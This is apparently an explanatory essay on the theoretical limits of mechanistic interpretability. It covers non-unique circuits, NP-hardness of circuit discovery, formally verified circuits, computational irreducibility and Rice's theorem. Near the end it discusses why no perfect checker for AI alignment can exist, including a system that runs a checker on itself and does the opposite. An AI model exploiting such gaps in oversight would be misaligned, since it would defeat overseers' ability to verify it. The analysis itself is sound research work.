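Two studies from 2026 looked for several explanations of the same behaviour in pretrained language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They ran an automatic circuit finder on five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others, and obtained 75 circuits.

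Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuit-finding method returns one of many interchangeable circuits each time it runs. It found different circuits for copying rare and common words, and the ones for rare words were larger. But the connections found for one group of words also helped with the others, and a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated runs on words of the same frequency also produced different circuits, so the differences between circuits don't show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. As a check, the researchers trained small models that did use different parts for two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

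This partly answers the worry that several explanations can fit equally well. If 75 circuits are samples of one mechanism with spare connections, researchers can look for what the circuits share. But it also means it would be a mistake to call a single circuit *the* circuit for a task, or to treat two different circuits as proof of two mechanisms.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) follows up a demonstration by Goodfire. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* from Qwen3-32B, the model answered a riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar", while removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer. Yavuz used similar questions and three smaller models. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question, whose answer was the intermediate step of the original (Simba in Goodfire's riddle).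 This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question.

He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the model's preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, but that pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

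Yavuz also found that comparing with random neurons isn't always enough. In a test on capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But when he gave the 12 neurons the activity they had on questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed, because they sent nearly the same signal whatever the question was. So they met the usual standard for holding something important about the question, even though, like the transistors that every game needs, they had nothing to do with the particular answer.

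### What a convincing experiment needs

These failures need different controls. Running a method on a randomised network shows whether it would have found the same thing where nothing was learned. Using activity from other questions shows whether a neuron carries anything specific to the question being studied. Testing a mapping on new material shows whether it has captured a rule or memorised examples. When Sutter and his co-authors tested their flexible mappings on names not used to train them, the scores fell sharply.

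Researchers should also state which rival explanation an experiment could rule out. For the two-step account of the Dallas question, the rival was a shortcut straight to Austin. But almost any damage to the model could seem to confirm the claim "this circuit is involved in arithmetic", which has no clear rival.

Meloux and colleagues want papers to specify which behaviour and inputs they cover, how uncertain the result is, and which alternatives have not been ruled out. If several circuits fit, a paper should report all of them instead of whichever one the software returned. *Certified Circuits (2026)* presents a method meant to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the examples used to find it change somewhat. This makes a result more repeatable, but a stable circuit can still leave out a duplicate route.

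Meeting these standards need not take much work. The comparison with random networks can use as few as 20 copies, and some versions randomise only one layer. Meloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to come up with hypotheses. That exemption would cover an attribution graph that nobody has tested yet.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

People disagree about how much it matters that several explanations fit equally well, because they want different things from an explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict or control the network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who can use either of two circuits to stop a model giving dangerous advice may not care which is "the" circuit, but they should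 care if the two imply different behavior on a prompt nobody has tried.

On a realist view, a network carries out one computation, and a faithful explanation describes it. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand. They hold that there is a fact about how faithful an explanation is, because we can compare its intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, with the network's. They have also proposed using virtues such as simplicity to choose between explanations that fit, as scientists do in other fields.

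Meloux and colleagues accept simplicity as a legitimate guide but point out that we can't always use it to choose between explanations, as with the two identical routes. They also argue that non-uniqueness should especially concern realists, because anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others.

The counting experiments weaken the realist position less than they seem to. The six-neuron network has 45,543 explanations by the standards that Méloux and colleagues tested, but it has one fixed set of weights, and anybody can use them to calculate what it will do under any intervention. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, a researcher can carry out that intervention and reject at least one of them. If they predict the same result for every possible intervention, choosing the wrong one will never lead to a wrong prediction.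 So the experiments rule out a single true explanation only for someone who relies on those particular tests. They don't show that complete understanding is impossible, because complete understanding requires correct answers to questions about the network, and two explanations can both provide those. In a network with billions of parameters, though, finding an intervention that separates two explanations could take a very long time.

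## The argument from computational complexity: too many experiments

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. To find out which ones it needs for turning towards food, a biologist could silence a group of neurons, watch the worm, and then try another group. Each neuron is either silenced or left alone, so there are 2³⁰² possible groups, or about 10⁹¹. A biologist who had tested a billion groups every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

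Some sceptics argue from numbers like these that nobody could ever completely understand a large network. They worry that finding a good explanation would take too long, even with perfect data. The argument therefore also applies to artificial networks, even though researchers can read every weight in them.

A problem can involve a huge number of possibilities and still be quick to solve. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of finding the shortest route on a map. There can be exponentially many routes between two places, yet a phone finds the shortest in a moment because a good method can rule out most routes without examining them. Showing that a question about a network is hopeless therefore requires showing that no such method exists for it.

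### Polynomial and exponential cost

Computer scientists judge a method by how the work it requires grows with the size of the problem, n. The growth is polynomial if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if the work grows like 2ⁿ, so that each additional neuron doubles it.

| Neurons (n) | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
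| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 302 | 91,204 | about 28 million | about 10⁹¹ |

Faster computers help far more when the number of steps grows polynomially with the number of neurons than when it grows exponentially. With a computer a thousand times faster, a method that takes n² steps for n neurons can handle about 32 times as many neurons in the same time, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about ten more. Researchers can copy an artificial network and experiment on all the copies at once, but if the method takes 2ⁿ steps, a million copies would allow only about twenty more neurons.

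### Turning one problem into another

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. An example is the clique problem, which is to decide whether, say, 50 people among a thousand all know each other. If someone names 50 people, a computer only has to check 1,225 pairs. Finding the 50 is much harder, and nobody has a method that is fast for every possible set of friendships.

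A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Clique is NP-complete, and so are hundreds of other problems that people have worked on for decades without finding a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

Researchers prove that a new problem is NP-hard with a reduction, which is a fast procedure for translating a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) does this by translating the clique problem into a question about a neural network.

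Suppose there are five people, Ana, Ben, Cem, Dita and Eli. The pairs of friends are Ana and Ben, Ben and Cem, Ana and Cem, Cem and Dita, and Dita and Eli. We want to know whether any three people are all friends with each other. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and one output neuron, twelve in all. The input neuron activates all the person neurons. A friendship neuron is active only if the neurons for both of its people are, and the output is 1 if at least three friendship neurons are active.

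The whole network outputs 1. Can we delete four neurons and still get a 1? The eight that remain must include the input, the output and at least three friendship neurons, which leaves room for only three people. Three people can have three friendships only if they are all friends with each other. So we can delete four neurons, but only by keeping Ana, Ben and Cem and their three friendships, along with the input and output.

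The same recipe works for any number of people. A fast method for finding small working parts of networks would therefore give a fast method for solving the clique problem, and hence every problem in NP.

### An animal with a fully controllable brain

Ramaswamy applied this kind of reasoning to neuroscience six years earlier. He imagined an experimenter with tools far better than today's, who knows how all of an animal's neurons connect, can record every one of them, and can stimulate or silence any group. The experimenter studies one behaviour, such as the animal signalling that it recognises an odour, and scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Ramaswamy says his results would hold even if the experimenter had an exact simulation of the animal's neurons to manipulate at will. Interpretability researchers have roughly this kind of access to the neural networks they study.

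He defines a degenerate circuit as a group of neurons that can produce the behaviour when all the others are silent. The whole nervous system always qualifies, but a smaller group may too. In one study he cites, animals could perform a simple motor task without the motor cortex. A degenerate circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it could produce the behaviour, and minimum if no other degenerate circuit has fewer neurons.

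A vital set is a group of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit, so silencing the group always stops the behaviour. Suppose an animal has three neurons, A, B and C, and can produce the behaviour with either A and B or A and C. Then A is a vital set by itself. B and C together are another, because the animal needs at least one of them.

Ramaswamy's six questions are:

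1. Find a degenerate circuit with k neurons, or establish that there is none.
2. Find a minimal degenerate circuit with k neurons, or establish that there is none.
3. Find a minimum degenerate circuit.
4. Find every neuron that is a vital set by itself.
5. Count the minimal vital sets with k neurons.
6. Find a minimal vital set with k neurons, or establish that there is none.

He calls an understanding comprehensive only if someone could use it to answer such questions quickly, which is close to what complete understanding means here. He shows that a fast general method for answering any of them would mean that P = NP, by reducing the clique problem to each of the first five questions and another NP-complete problem to the sixth. He concludes that, unless P = NP, every method will sometimes need exponentially many experiments. Dividing the brain into modules does not necessarily help, since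 the fifth question is hard even though the circuit he built for it is made of separate modules.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial methods, but not methods whose running time lies between polynomial and exponential. Ruling those out requires the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that is also unproven. The proof also limits the total work rather than the number of experiments. An experimenter might learn all the connection strengths from a modest number of experiments and then need exponential time for the calculations. This distinction matters little for an artificial network, because the experiments are calculations too.

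Ramaswamy also estimated how many experiments are feasible. He compared the number of neurons in nine kinds of animal, from *C. elegans* to the elephant, with their average lifespans in seconds. Even if each experiment took one second and the next began immediately, most of these animals would die before the experimenter had done one experiment per neuron. A person who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds. For a large brain, which Ramaswamy rounds to 100 billion neurons, that is enough time for one experiment for every 40 neurons. Shortening each experiment to a tenth of a second would still allow only one for every four neurons.

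The lifespan estimate does not apply to artificial networks, because they do not die and researchers can run them as often as their budget allows. The hardness proofs might apply, and Ramaswamy suggested that a similar barrier could exist for deep networks. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) also proved that the task stays hard when many practical obstacles are removed, and that even approximating it is hard. But both studies modelled nervous systems as general graphs, so neither established whether the proofs hold for the networks that companies train.

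### The same questions about artificial networks

Adolfi and colleagues filled this gap by studying multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network in a transformer's MLP layers. Their results are therefore also relevant to language models, at least when researchers look for circuits one neuron at a time.

Their central object is the sufficient circuit, the counterpart of Ramaswamy's degenerate circuit. If M(x) is the network's output on input x, and C(x) is the output when we keep only the neurons in C and delete the rest, then C is sufficient for x if

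C(x) = M(x).

The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so researchers look for a small one, with at most u neurons. In the local version of the problem, the circuit only has to match the network on particular known inputs. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is NP-complete. In the global version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. This version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder.

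We can check a proposed local circuit by running it on the known inputs. A global circuit must work on all inputs, and a network with only 100 on-or-off input units has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. The local problem is to decide whether a suitable circuit exists. The global problem is to decide whether there is a circuit whose outputs match the network's for every input, and that last condition puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ.

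Because the local problem is NP-complete, researchers can efficiently translate it into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but programs for solving it often work well in practice. Under standard assumptions, the global problem has no such efficient translation.

Making the network shallow does not help. In the friendship example, the network has four layers however many people there are, one input neuron, one output neuron, and no weight larger than 1, so limiting any of these features leaves the problem as hard as before. Adolfi and colleagues also studied the related problem of finding a small set of input values that fixes the network's answer. They proved that it is hard with just one hidden layer, which strengthens earlier results such as those in *Model Interpretability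 through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). Limiting both depth and width does help, but only because the network then has few neurons.

The search can remain hard even when the circuit is tiny. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten neurons from a million. Ideally, a method's running time would grow steeply with the size of the circuit but only moderately with the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no such method exists in general, unless a second widely held assumption about complexity, similar to P ≠ NP, is false.

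The proofs also cover five kinds of approximation, since a researcher might settle for an approximate answer. Two allow the circuit to be somewhat too large, either by a fixed number of neurons or by a percentage that the researcher can make as small as they like by spending more time. The other three allow the method to be wrong in a small number of cases, to be right only with high probability, or to be always right but only usually fast. None of these is possible in general for the smallest sufficient circuit, again under standard assumptions. The proofs for sufficient circuits do not clearly exclude looser guarantees, such as a circuit at most ten times larger than necessary.

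Other common experiments have similar problems. One formal question is whether copying the activity of at most k neurons from one input can make the network give that input's answer on a set of other inputs. This question is NP-complete for a given set of inputs. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar experiment when they made Claude answer "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas, but they used an attribution graph to choose which features to change instead of searching through all possible groups. Testing a choice takes only a few runs. The proofs concern methods that must always succeed, so they don't rule out finding the right neurons with a good guess.

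### Circuits that pass the test and fail elsewhere

Researchers find circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour on their test prompts but fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues connect these failures, which some researchers call interpretability illusions, to the difference in complexity between local and global problems.

Suppose a model refuses a request if one neuron detects bombs or another detects poisons. On a hundred prompts about bombs, the bomb neuron and the output neuron form a small, sufficient circuit that passes every test. But this circuit doesn't refuse requests about poisons. The search still succeeded, because the researcher only asked for a circuit that worked on those hundred prompts.

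More test prompts would catch this mistake, but no ordinary collection of prompts covers all inputs. The complexity results make it unlikely that a fast method could always derive the global answer from the local one. A local circuit may still generalise well if the model uses the same mechanism throughout, but researchers have to establish that separately.

### Questions with fast answers

Adolfi and colleagues also looked for useful questions that a computer can answer quickly. One is which neurons respond to a concept. Given one set of inputs that contain the concept and another set that do not, we want every neuron whose activation is at or above some threshold on all of the first set and below it on all of the second. The computer needs to run the network only once on each input and record the activations, however many combinations of neurons there are. It can also quickly test whether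 switching off each of these neurons affects a behaviour.

This may be one reason why researchers have got further with labelling neurons than with working out how they act together.

Another manageable question is whether a behaviour would survive damage to a chosen set of neurons. If the set has 20 neurons, there are about a million combinations to switch off, and a computer can try them all even if the network has billions of neurons. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron added to the set, so this works only when a researcher has already narrowed the search.

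The most interesting question that can be answered quickly is about quasi-minimal circuits, which are a weaker kind of minimal circuit. Removing any neuron from a minimal circuit breaks the behaviour, but in a quasi-minimal circuit we know this is true of at least one neuron, and the others may or may not matter.

Suppose we put a network's million neurons in a fixed order and plan to remove them from the front. The network works with none removed and fails with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more neuron must turn a working network into a failing one.

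We remove the first 500,000 neurons, and the network still works. We then restore them and remove the first 750,000, and it fails. There must be a breaking point between the two, so we try 625,000. Each test halves the interval, and after 20 tests it contains a single neuron, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. We might find that the network works without the first 637,412 neurons but fails without the first 637,413. The remaining 362,588 neurons are then a quasi-minimal circuit, and neuron 637,413 is its known breaking point.

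The appendix to Adolfi and colleagues' paper uses the same halving procedure but allows any rule for ordering the neurons. For example, a researcher could first remove the neurons that seem to affect the output least, which may leave a smaller circuit. The appendix gives the running time as roughly n log n, which includes the work of running the network in each test, whereas 20 is only the number of tests. Ramaswamy had described the same method for brains, and it would take about 37 experiments for 100 billion neurons.

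The result is useful but modest. Most of the 362,588 neurons could be irrelevant, and removing neurons in a different order could lead to another circuit and another breaking point. The network might start working again after we remove more neurons, for instance if one of them had been suppressing the right answer. The procedure also tests only the inputs we chose. No one yet knows whether there is a fast method for finding quasi-minimal circuits that work on all inputs.

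Many existing tools may be finding quasi-minimal circuits. One well-known automatic method removes a network's components one at a time and leaves a component out if the behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues think this method is unlikely to solve the hard problems because it runs in polynomial time, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why such tools produce interesting results, yet their circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

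### How much the proofs show

Both barrier results depend on P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. If P equalled NP, the local and global problems could both be solved in polynomial time. Few computer scientists expect this, so a sceptic can reasonably assume P ≠ NP. But "impossible in principle" then means impossible if a widely believed conjecture is true.

A more serious limitation is that the proofs concern worst cases. They show that no fast method works on every network, but a method could fail on the friendship networks and still work on every network that training produces. Ramaswamy replies that his hard circuits look rather simple, so circuits that do more complicated things might be at least as hard to understand. He also showed that the construction still works with inhibitory neurons, few two-way connections and no large groups of fully connected neurons, which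 makes it more like a real brain. But he built these circuits around a hidden puzzle, and nobody has shown that evolution or training tends to produce circuits like that.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, such as many duplicate routes. A search would then be more likely to find a working circuit, but researchers would be left with several competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this possibility, citing studies in which automatic methods returned circuits that were unfaithful, unnecessarily large, or very different from one task to the next. This evidence is fairly weak, because poor methods can also fail on easy problems. The studies show that current tools are unreliable, but not how much of the failure is due to the networks themselves.

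The proofs also cannot show that one particular network is intractable to analyze. NP-hardness describes how the required computation grows across an infinite family of problems, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is a single network of fixed size. Its smallest circuit for a task might be easy or hard to find. The theorems give us reason not to expect a general method that is guaranteed to find such circuits efficiently.

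It is also unclear what these problems have to do with understanding. We know exactly how the friendship network works, because each neuron stands for one person or one friendship and the output neuron counts. Yet with enough people, we could not quickly find its smallest working part. Likewise, few of the engineers who understand Jonas and Kording's games console chip could name the smallest set of transistors that would still start Donkey Kong, and they have little reason to care.

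A sceptic can answer that complete understanding was supposed to cover any question about internal causes, including which circuit is the smallest sufficient one. The argument succeeds on that definition. If P ≠ NP, there are networks nobody can completely understand, however good their tools. But the same is true of ordinary computer programs and electronic circuits that people designed themselves, so the conclusion is much less alarming than it sounds. It gives no reason to think that researchers cannot find out why a model refuses a request or whether it plans a rhyme.

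Adolfi and colleagues also write that the hardness of many questions "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models". They suggest looking for features of real networks that limit the computation needed, and designing questions that are easier to answer but still useful. Ramaswamy likewise recommends using theories about particular kinds of circuit to choose experiments. For example, if a behaviour depends on a chain of neurons passing a signal along, breaking any link should stop it, so there is no need to search all possible groups of neurons.

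### Circuits with a guarantee

Researchers can also solve the problem for small networks if they accept that it takes a lot of computation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) develops methods for finding circuits with mathematical guarantees. An ordinary search checks a circuit on a few examples, while these methods prove that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the network's output for every input in a region around those examples. This problem lies between the local and global ones, because the region contains infinitely many inputs but only a small part of all possible inputs.

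To get the proof, they join the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then checks whether any input in the region could make the two outputs differ by more than the allowed amount. The verifier calculates limits on the neurons' values across the whole region and splits the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose.

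Hadad and colleagues tested this on four small image networks. Each circuit had to work for three images and for every slight variation of them in which no pixel changed by more than a set amount. The circuits were made of single neurons in the network for handwritten digits, and of filters in the other three. A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

| Network's task | Parts in network | Ordinary search: time and circuit size | Ordinary circuits that held across the region | Guaranteed search: time and circuit size |
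|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a plane on a runway | 8 | 0.01 seconds, 5.8 parts | 9.5% | 3 minutes, 6.8 parts |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 0.3 seconds, 12.6 parts | 19.2% | 10 minutes, 15.8 parts |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.1 seconds, 28.9 parts | 27.6% | 17 minutes, 29.6 parts |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 0.2 seconds, 16.5 parts | 46.5% | 50 minutes, 19.2 parts |

The times and sizes are averages for one circuit. The ordinary circuits had passed their tests on the three images, but most of them failed on at least one nearly identical image. This is direct evidence that a circuit can pass a few tests without working in general. The guaranteed circuits always held, and most were only slightly larger. The comparison leaves out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier could not decide in time whether the ordinary circuit held.

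A second guarantee concerns the neurons outside the circuit, which experimenters usually set to zero or to their average activity. A circuit that works with one choice may fail with another. Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit works for every pattern of activity these neurons could have on inputs in the region. This took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Only 33% to 63% of the ordinary circuits met the same standard. For the network that recognises everyday objects, the guaranteed circuit kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so it was hardly simpler than the network.

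They also studied how small a circuit is guaranteed to be. In their toy example, a network has two on-or-off inputs, A and B, and six parts. Part 1 outputs B, parts 2 and 3 each output A, parts 4 and 5 each output A XOR B, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1, so its output always equals B. They describe four circuits that also output B, each with a stronger guarantee about its size than the one before.

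| Kind of circuit | Guarantee | Parts kept in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some known part breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

Stronger guarantees generally need more checks. For a network with 72 parts, the halving procedure needs about seven checks, while guaranteeing local minimality by repeatedly trying to remove each part could take more than 2,600. Hadad and colleagues found a case where a stronger guarantee needs fewer checks. If adding parts to a working circuit can never break it, trying to remove each part once is enough to produce a subset-minimal circuit. They proved that this condition holds for certain combinations of their guarantees.

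To look for the smallest circuit, they collected small groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. Any working circuit must contain at least one part from each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. In some runs on the handwritten digits, they found circuits that reached this limit, so no smaller circuit could have worked. Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in general, but they solved it in those cases.

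These results do not show that the method will work on a language model. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel in the digit images to vary five times as much, the average guaranteed circuit grew from about 16 neurons to about 29, close to the whole network, and the search took almost three times as long. Verification is NP-hard for networks of this type. The best verifiers can handle models with around a million parameters, and a language model with 200 billion parameters is 200,000 times larger. The verifiers also still have trouble with transformers.

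## The argument from irreducibility and undecidability: no shortcut to prediction

Hadad and colleagues' verifiers establish what a small network does on infinitely many inputs without running it on each one. Some sceptics think large networks allow few such shortcuts, so the only way to find out what one will do is to run it. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram bases this view on an idea called computational irreducibility. Others rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what one computer program can determine about another.

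### Rule 30

A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out what it will do with much less effort than the system itself takes to do it. Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In Rule 30, the next colour of a cell depends on its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule is:

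| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single black cell, the first few rows are:

```
row 0        1
row 1       111
row 2      11001
row 3     1101111
row 4    110010001
row 5   11011110111
```

The middle cell of row 2 is white, for example, because the three cells above it are all black, and the table maps 111 to 0. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. Finding the color of the middle cell of row one million by following the rule requires computing about half a trillion cells.

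Rule 254 is much easier to predict. It makes a cell black if any of the three cells above it is black, so each row is a solid block two cells wider than the last. We can therefore work out that row one million has 2,000,001 black cells without computing the rows in between.

Irreducibility is a matter of degree. A table with 32 entries would let a computer jump two rows of Rule 30 at a time, which saves some work. The stronger claim is that no method saves much work. For Rule 30, this is a conjecture based on how random the pattern looks and the lack of a known shortcut.

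### Wolfram's minimal learning machines

Wolfram wanted to know whether training produces irreducible computations. Ordinary networks are hard to inspect, so he trained much simpler systems. He began with a network of about 100 parameters that had learned a simple function, and found that a network could still learn the function when each neuron received input from at most two others. He then replaced the neurons with black and white cells. In what he calls a rule array, each cell follows one of two fixed rules at each step, and training determines which one. To train the array, he changed one rule at random, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated the process.

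One task was to start with a single black cell and produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. An engineer could solve this by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place. The random search usually missed that solution but easily found others. Most were complicated patterns that lasted 50 steps for no reason Wolfram could see, and each new search found a different one. In another version, with different rules and a target of 30 steps, one search tried 1,705 changes, and 780 of them contributed to the final array.

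He also trained an array to compute the simple function. The position of a black cell in the top row stood for the input, and its position in the bottom row stood for the answer. After 50,000 changes, the array approximated the function closely, but again he could not identify a mechanism.

The messy solutions were often smaller than the readable ones. The table for Rule 30 is equivalent to the formula

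new cell = left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right).

Wolfram turned this formula into a rule array by hand, and anyone who has the formula can follow how the array works. But the smallest arrays that compute the same function are considerably smaller than his and have no structure that helps a reader.

Wolfram concludes that training picks out behaviour that "happens to work" from the enormous variety that simple programs can produce, rather than constructing mechanisms as an engineer would. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, so that its pattern mostly reflects which stones were there. A person can trace every step of such a computation, but Wolfram expects no "global human-level explanation" of why the steps lead to the right answer. He also sees a trade-off, because forcing training to produce understandable systems would rule out the irreducible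 computations that he thinks much of machine learning's success depends on.

Wolfram's experiments show that trial and error can produce a working system with no visible plan, but they are much weaker evidence that the system has no explanation. He judged the arrays mainly by looking at pictures of them, without interventions like those Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude, and he expects the computations to be irreducible but does not prove it. The search method also mattered. When he started from a uniform array and always made the single most helpful change, the search reached the target lifetime by a slow but "mechanical" path. Ordinary network training is more like this method than like random changes, although in Wolfram's system the method got stuck on the harder task of learning the function.

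### Agents, ecosystems and regulators

Peter Park, in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), had already applied irreducibility to advanced AI agents acting in the world. He compared them to ecosystems. Astronomers can predict the Earth's orbit far ahead with a simplified model, but ecologists often can't predict what an invasive species will do, because an ecosystem has many interacting parts and can enter states nobody has seen before. Park expected the same difficulty with an agent and its surroundings. Someone might know everything about the agent's internals and still not know what situations it will meet. Even with full knowledge of the situation, he argued, the most efficient way to predict the agent is to run it in an exact copy of that situation.

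Park thought simplified models could still make reliable predictions of limited scope. Evolutionary biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, but they can't predict most other traits this way. For AI safety, he therefore preferred simple measures, such as limiting what an agent can do, to a detailed study of its circuits. He allowed that the detailed study might succeed with enough time and computing power, and concluded only that it would probably be too slow.

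Park's example was the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion programme that aimed to simulate a brain and, in his view, failed because brains are irreducible. Commenters on his post pointed out that bad management could explain the failure just as well. One failed project isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Its researchers also could not read every connection in a brain, the way people can in a neural network.

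In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, responded to US senators who had suggested that opaque AI systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. The essay probably appeared in late August 2024 or soon afterwards, since it calls Wolfram's August essay new. Ball argued that neural networks, like markets, are emergent orders, whose organisation nobody planned. He said such orders are almost always inscrutable because they come from a long search for whatever works. Engineers may make networks very predictable, but he thought that regulations expecting perfect explanations were "unlikely to age well".

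In the comments on Hyperdimensional, a reader objected that markets keep adapting, while a trained network stays fixed. Ball replied that the network is a "frozen" emergent order and would still be hard to explain fully, though interpretability might take us as far as we need. But an unplanned origin is weak evidence of irreducibility. Ball's own examples of emergent order include crystals, which are small patterns repeated many times. His advice to regulators is still sound, simply because nobody can currently provide the perfect explanations such rules would demand.

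A more recent paper, Cheng's (2026) *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a stronger claim on less evidence. Cheng reasons that a complete set of readable rules for a language model would be an expert system, the kind of hand-written rule program popular in the 1980s, and that no such set can exist because expert systems are weaker than language models. But Cheng confuses the expert systems that people managed to write with all the ones that could exist. A set of rules extracted from a network could be far larger than anything a team wrote by interviewing experts.

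### What Rice's theorem proves

Rice's theorem is about programs in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. Each program computes a partial function, which means that on each input it either gives an output or runs for ever. A property of these functions is non-trivial if some programs compute functions that have it and others don't. The theorem is that, for any non-trivial property, no program can take any program as input and always answer correctly whether its function has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

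Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints a certain password. For any program M and input i, we could write a new program that runs M on i with its output hidden, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if M eventually stops, so the checker could tell us whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to show that no perfect checker for AI systems can exist. If one did, someone could write a system that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

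Several recent papers apply the theorem to AI agents. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must stay within its refund limit. No analysis of arbitrary programs can catch every violation, raise no false alarms and always finish, so practical tools give up at least one of these. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that interact with their surroundings, by treating the whole interaction as one computation.

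Rice's theorem concerns only what a program does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) emphasises this limit, but argues that safety, too, is a matter of what a system does. Interpretability researchers often ask how a network produces its answer, such as whether a "Texas" feature helped to activate "say Austin". Rice's theorem does not cover that question, because two networks can give identical answers and still differ on it. Similar proofs show that some internal questions are undecidable for programs that may run for ever, such as whether a program will ever reach a particular line of its code.

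### Fixed networks, loops and memory

One pass through a language model is much simpler than an arbitrary program. The model performs a fixed sequence of calculations, always stops, and has a finite number of possible inputs. As Melo and colleagues point out, if the input is L bits long, a computer could try all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output. Any question about those outputs is therefore decidable. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with L, so nobody could try them all for a language model.

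Generating text repeats this pass in a loop. If the model takes only the last 1,000 tokens as input and always picks the most likely next token, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier input, after which it repeats itself. Its behaviour is therefore still decidable in principle, however long it runs.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant when the model can also write to and read from an external memory of unlimited size. The system might then never return to an earlier state, and it may be able to run any program. If it can, no general method could determine, for every starting prompt, whether this agent will ever print the password. Real agents come close to this arrangement when they save notes and files between steps.

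Every physical computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking these questions are decidable for all of them. Melo and colleagues reply that this makes little practical difference, because even one megabit of memory has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. But finite precision can matter a good deal in an actual network. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) includes a design that stores its whole memory in the digits of a number. Each time the network removes an item, the rounding errors grow, and one version becomes unreliable after about eight removals.

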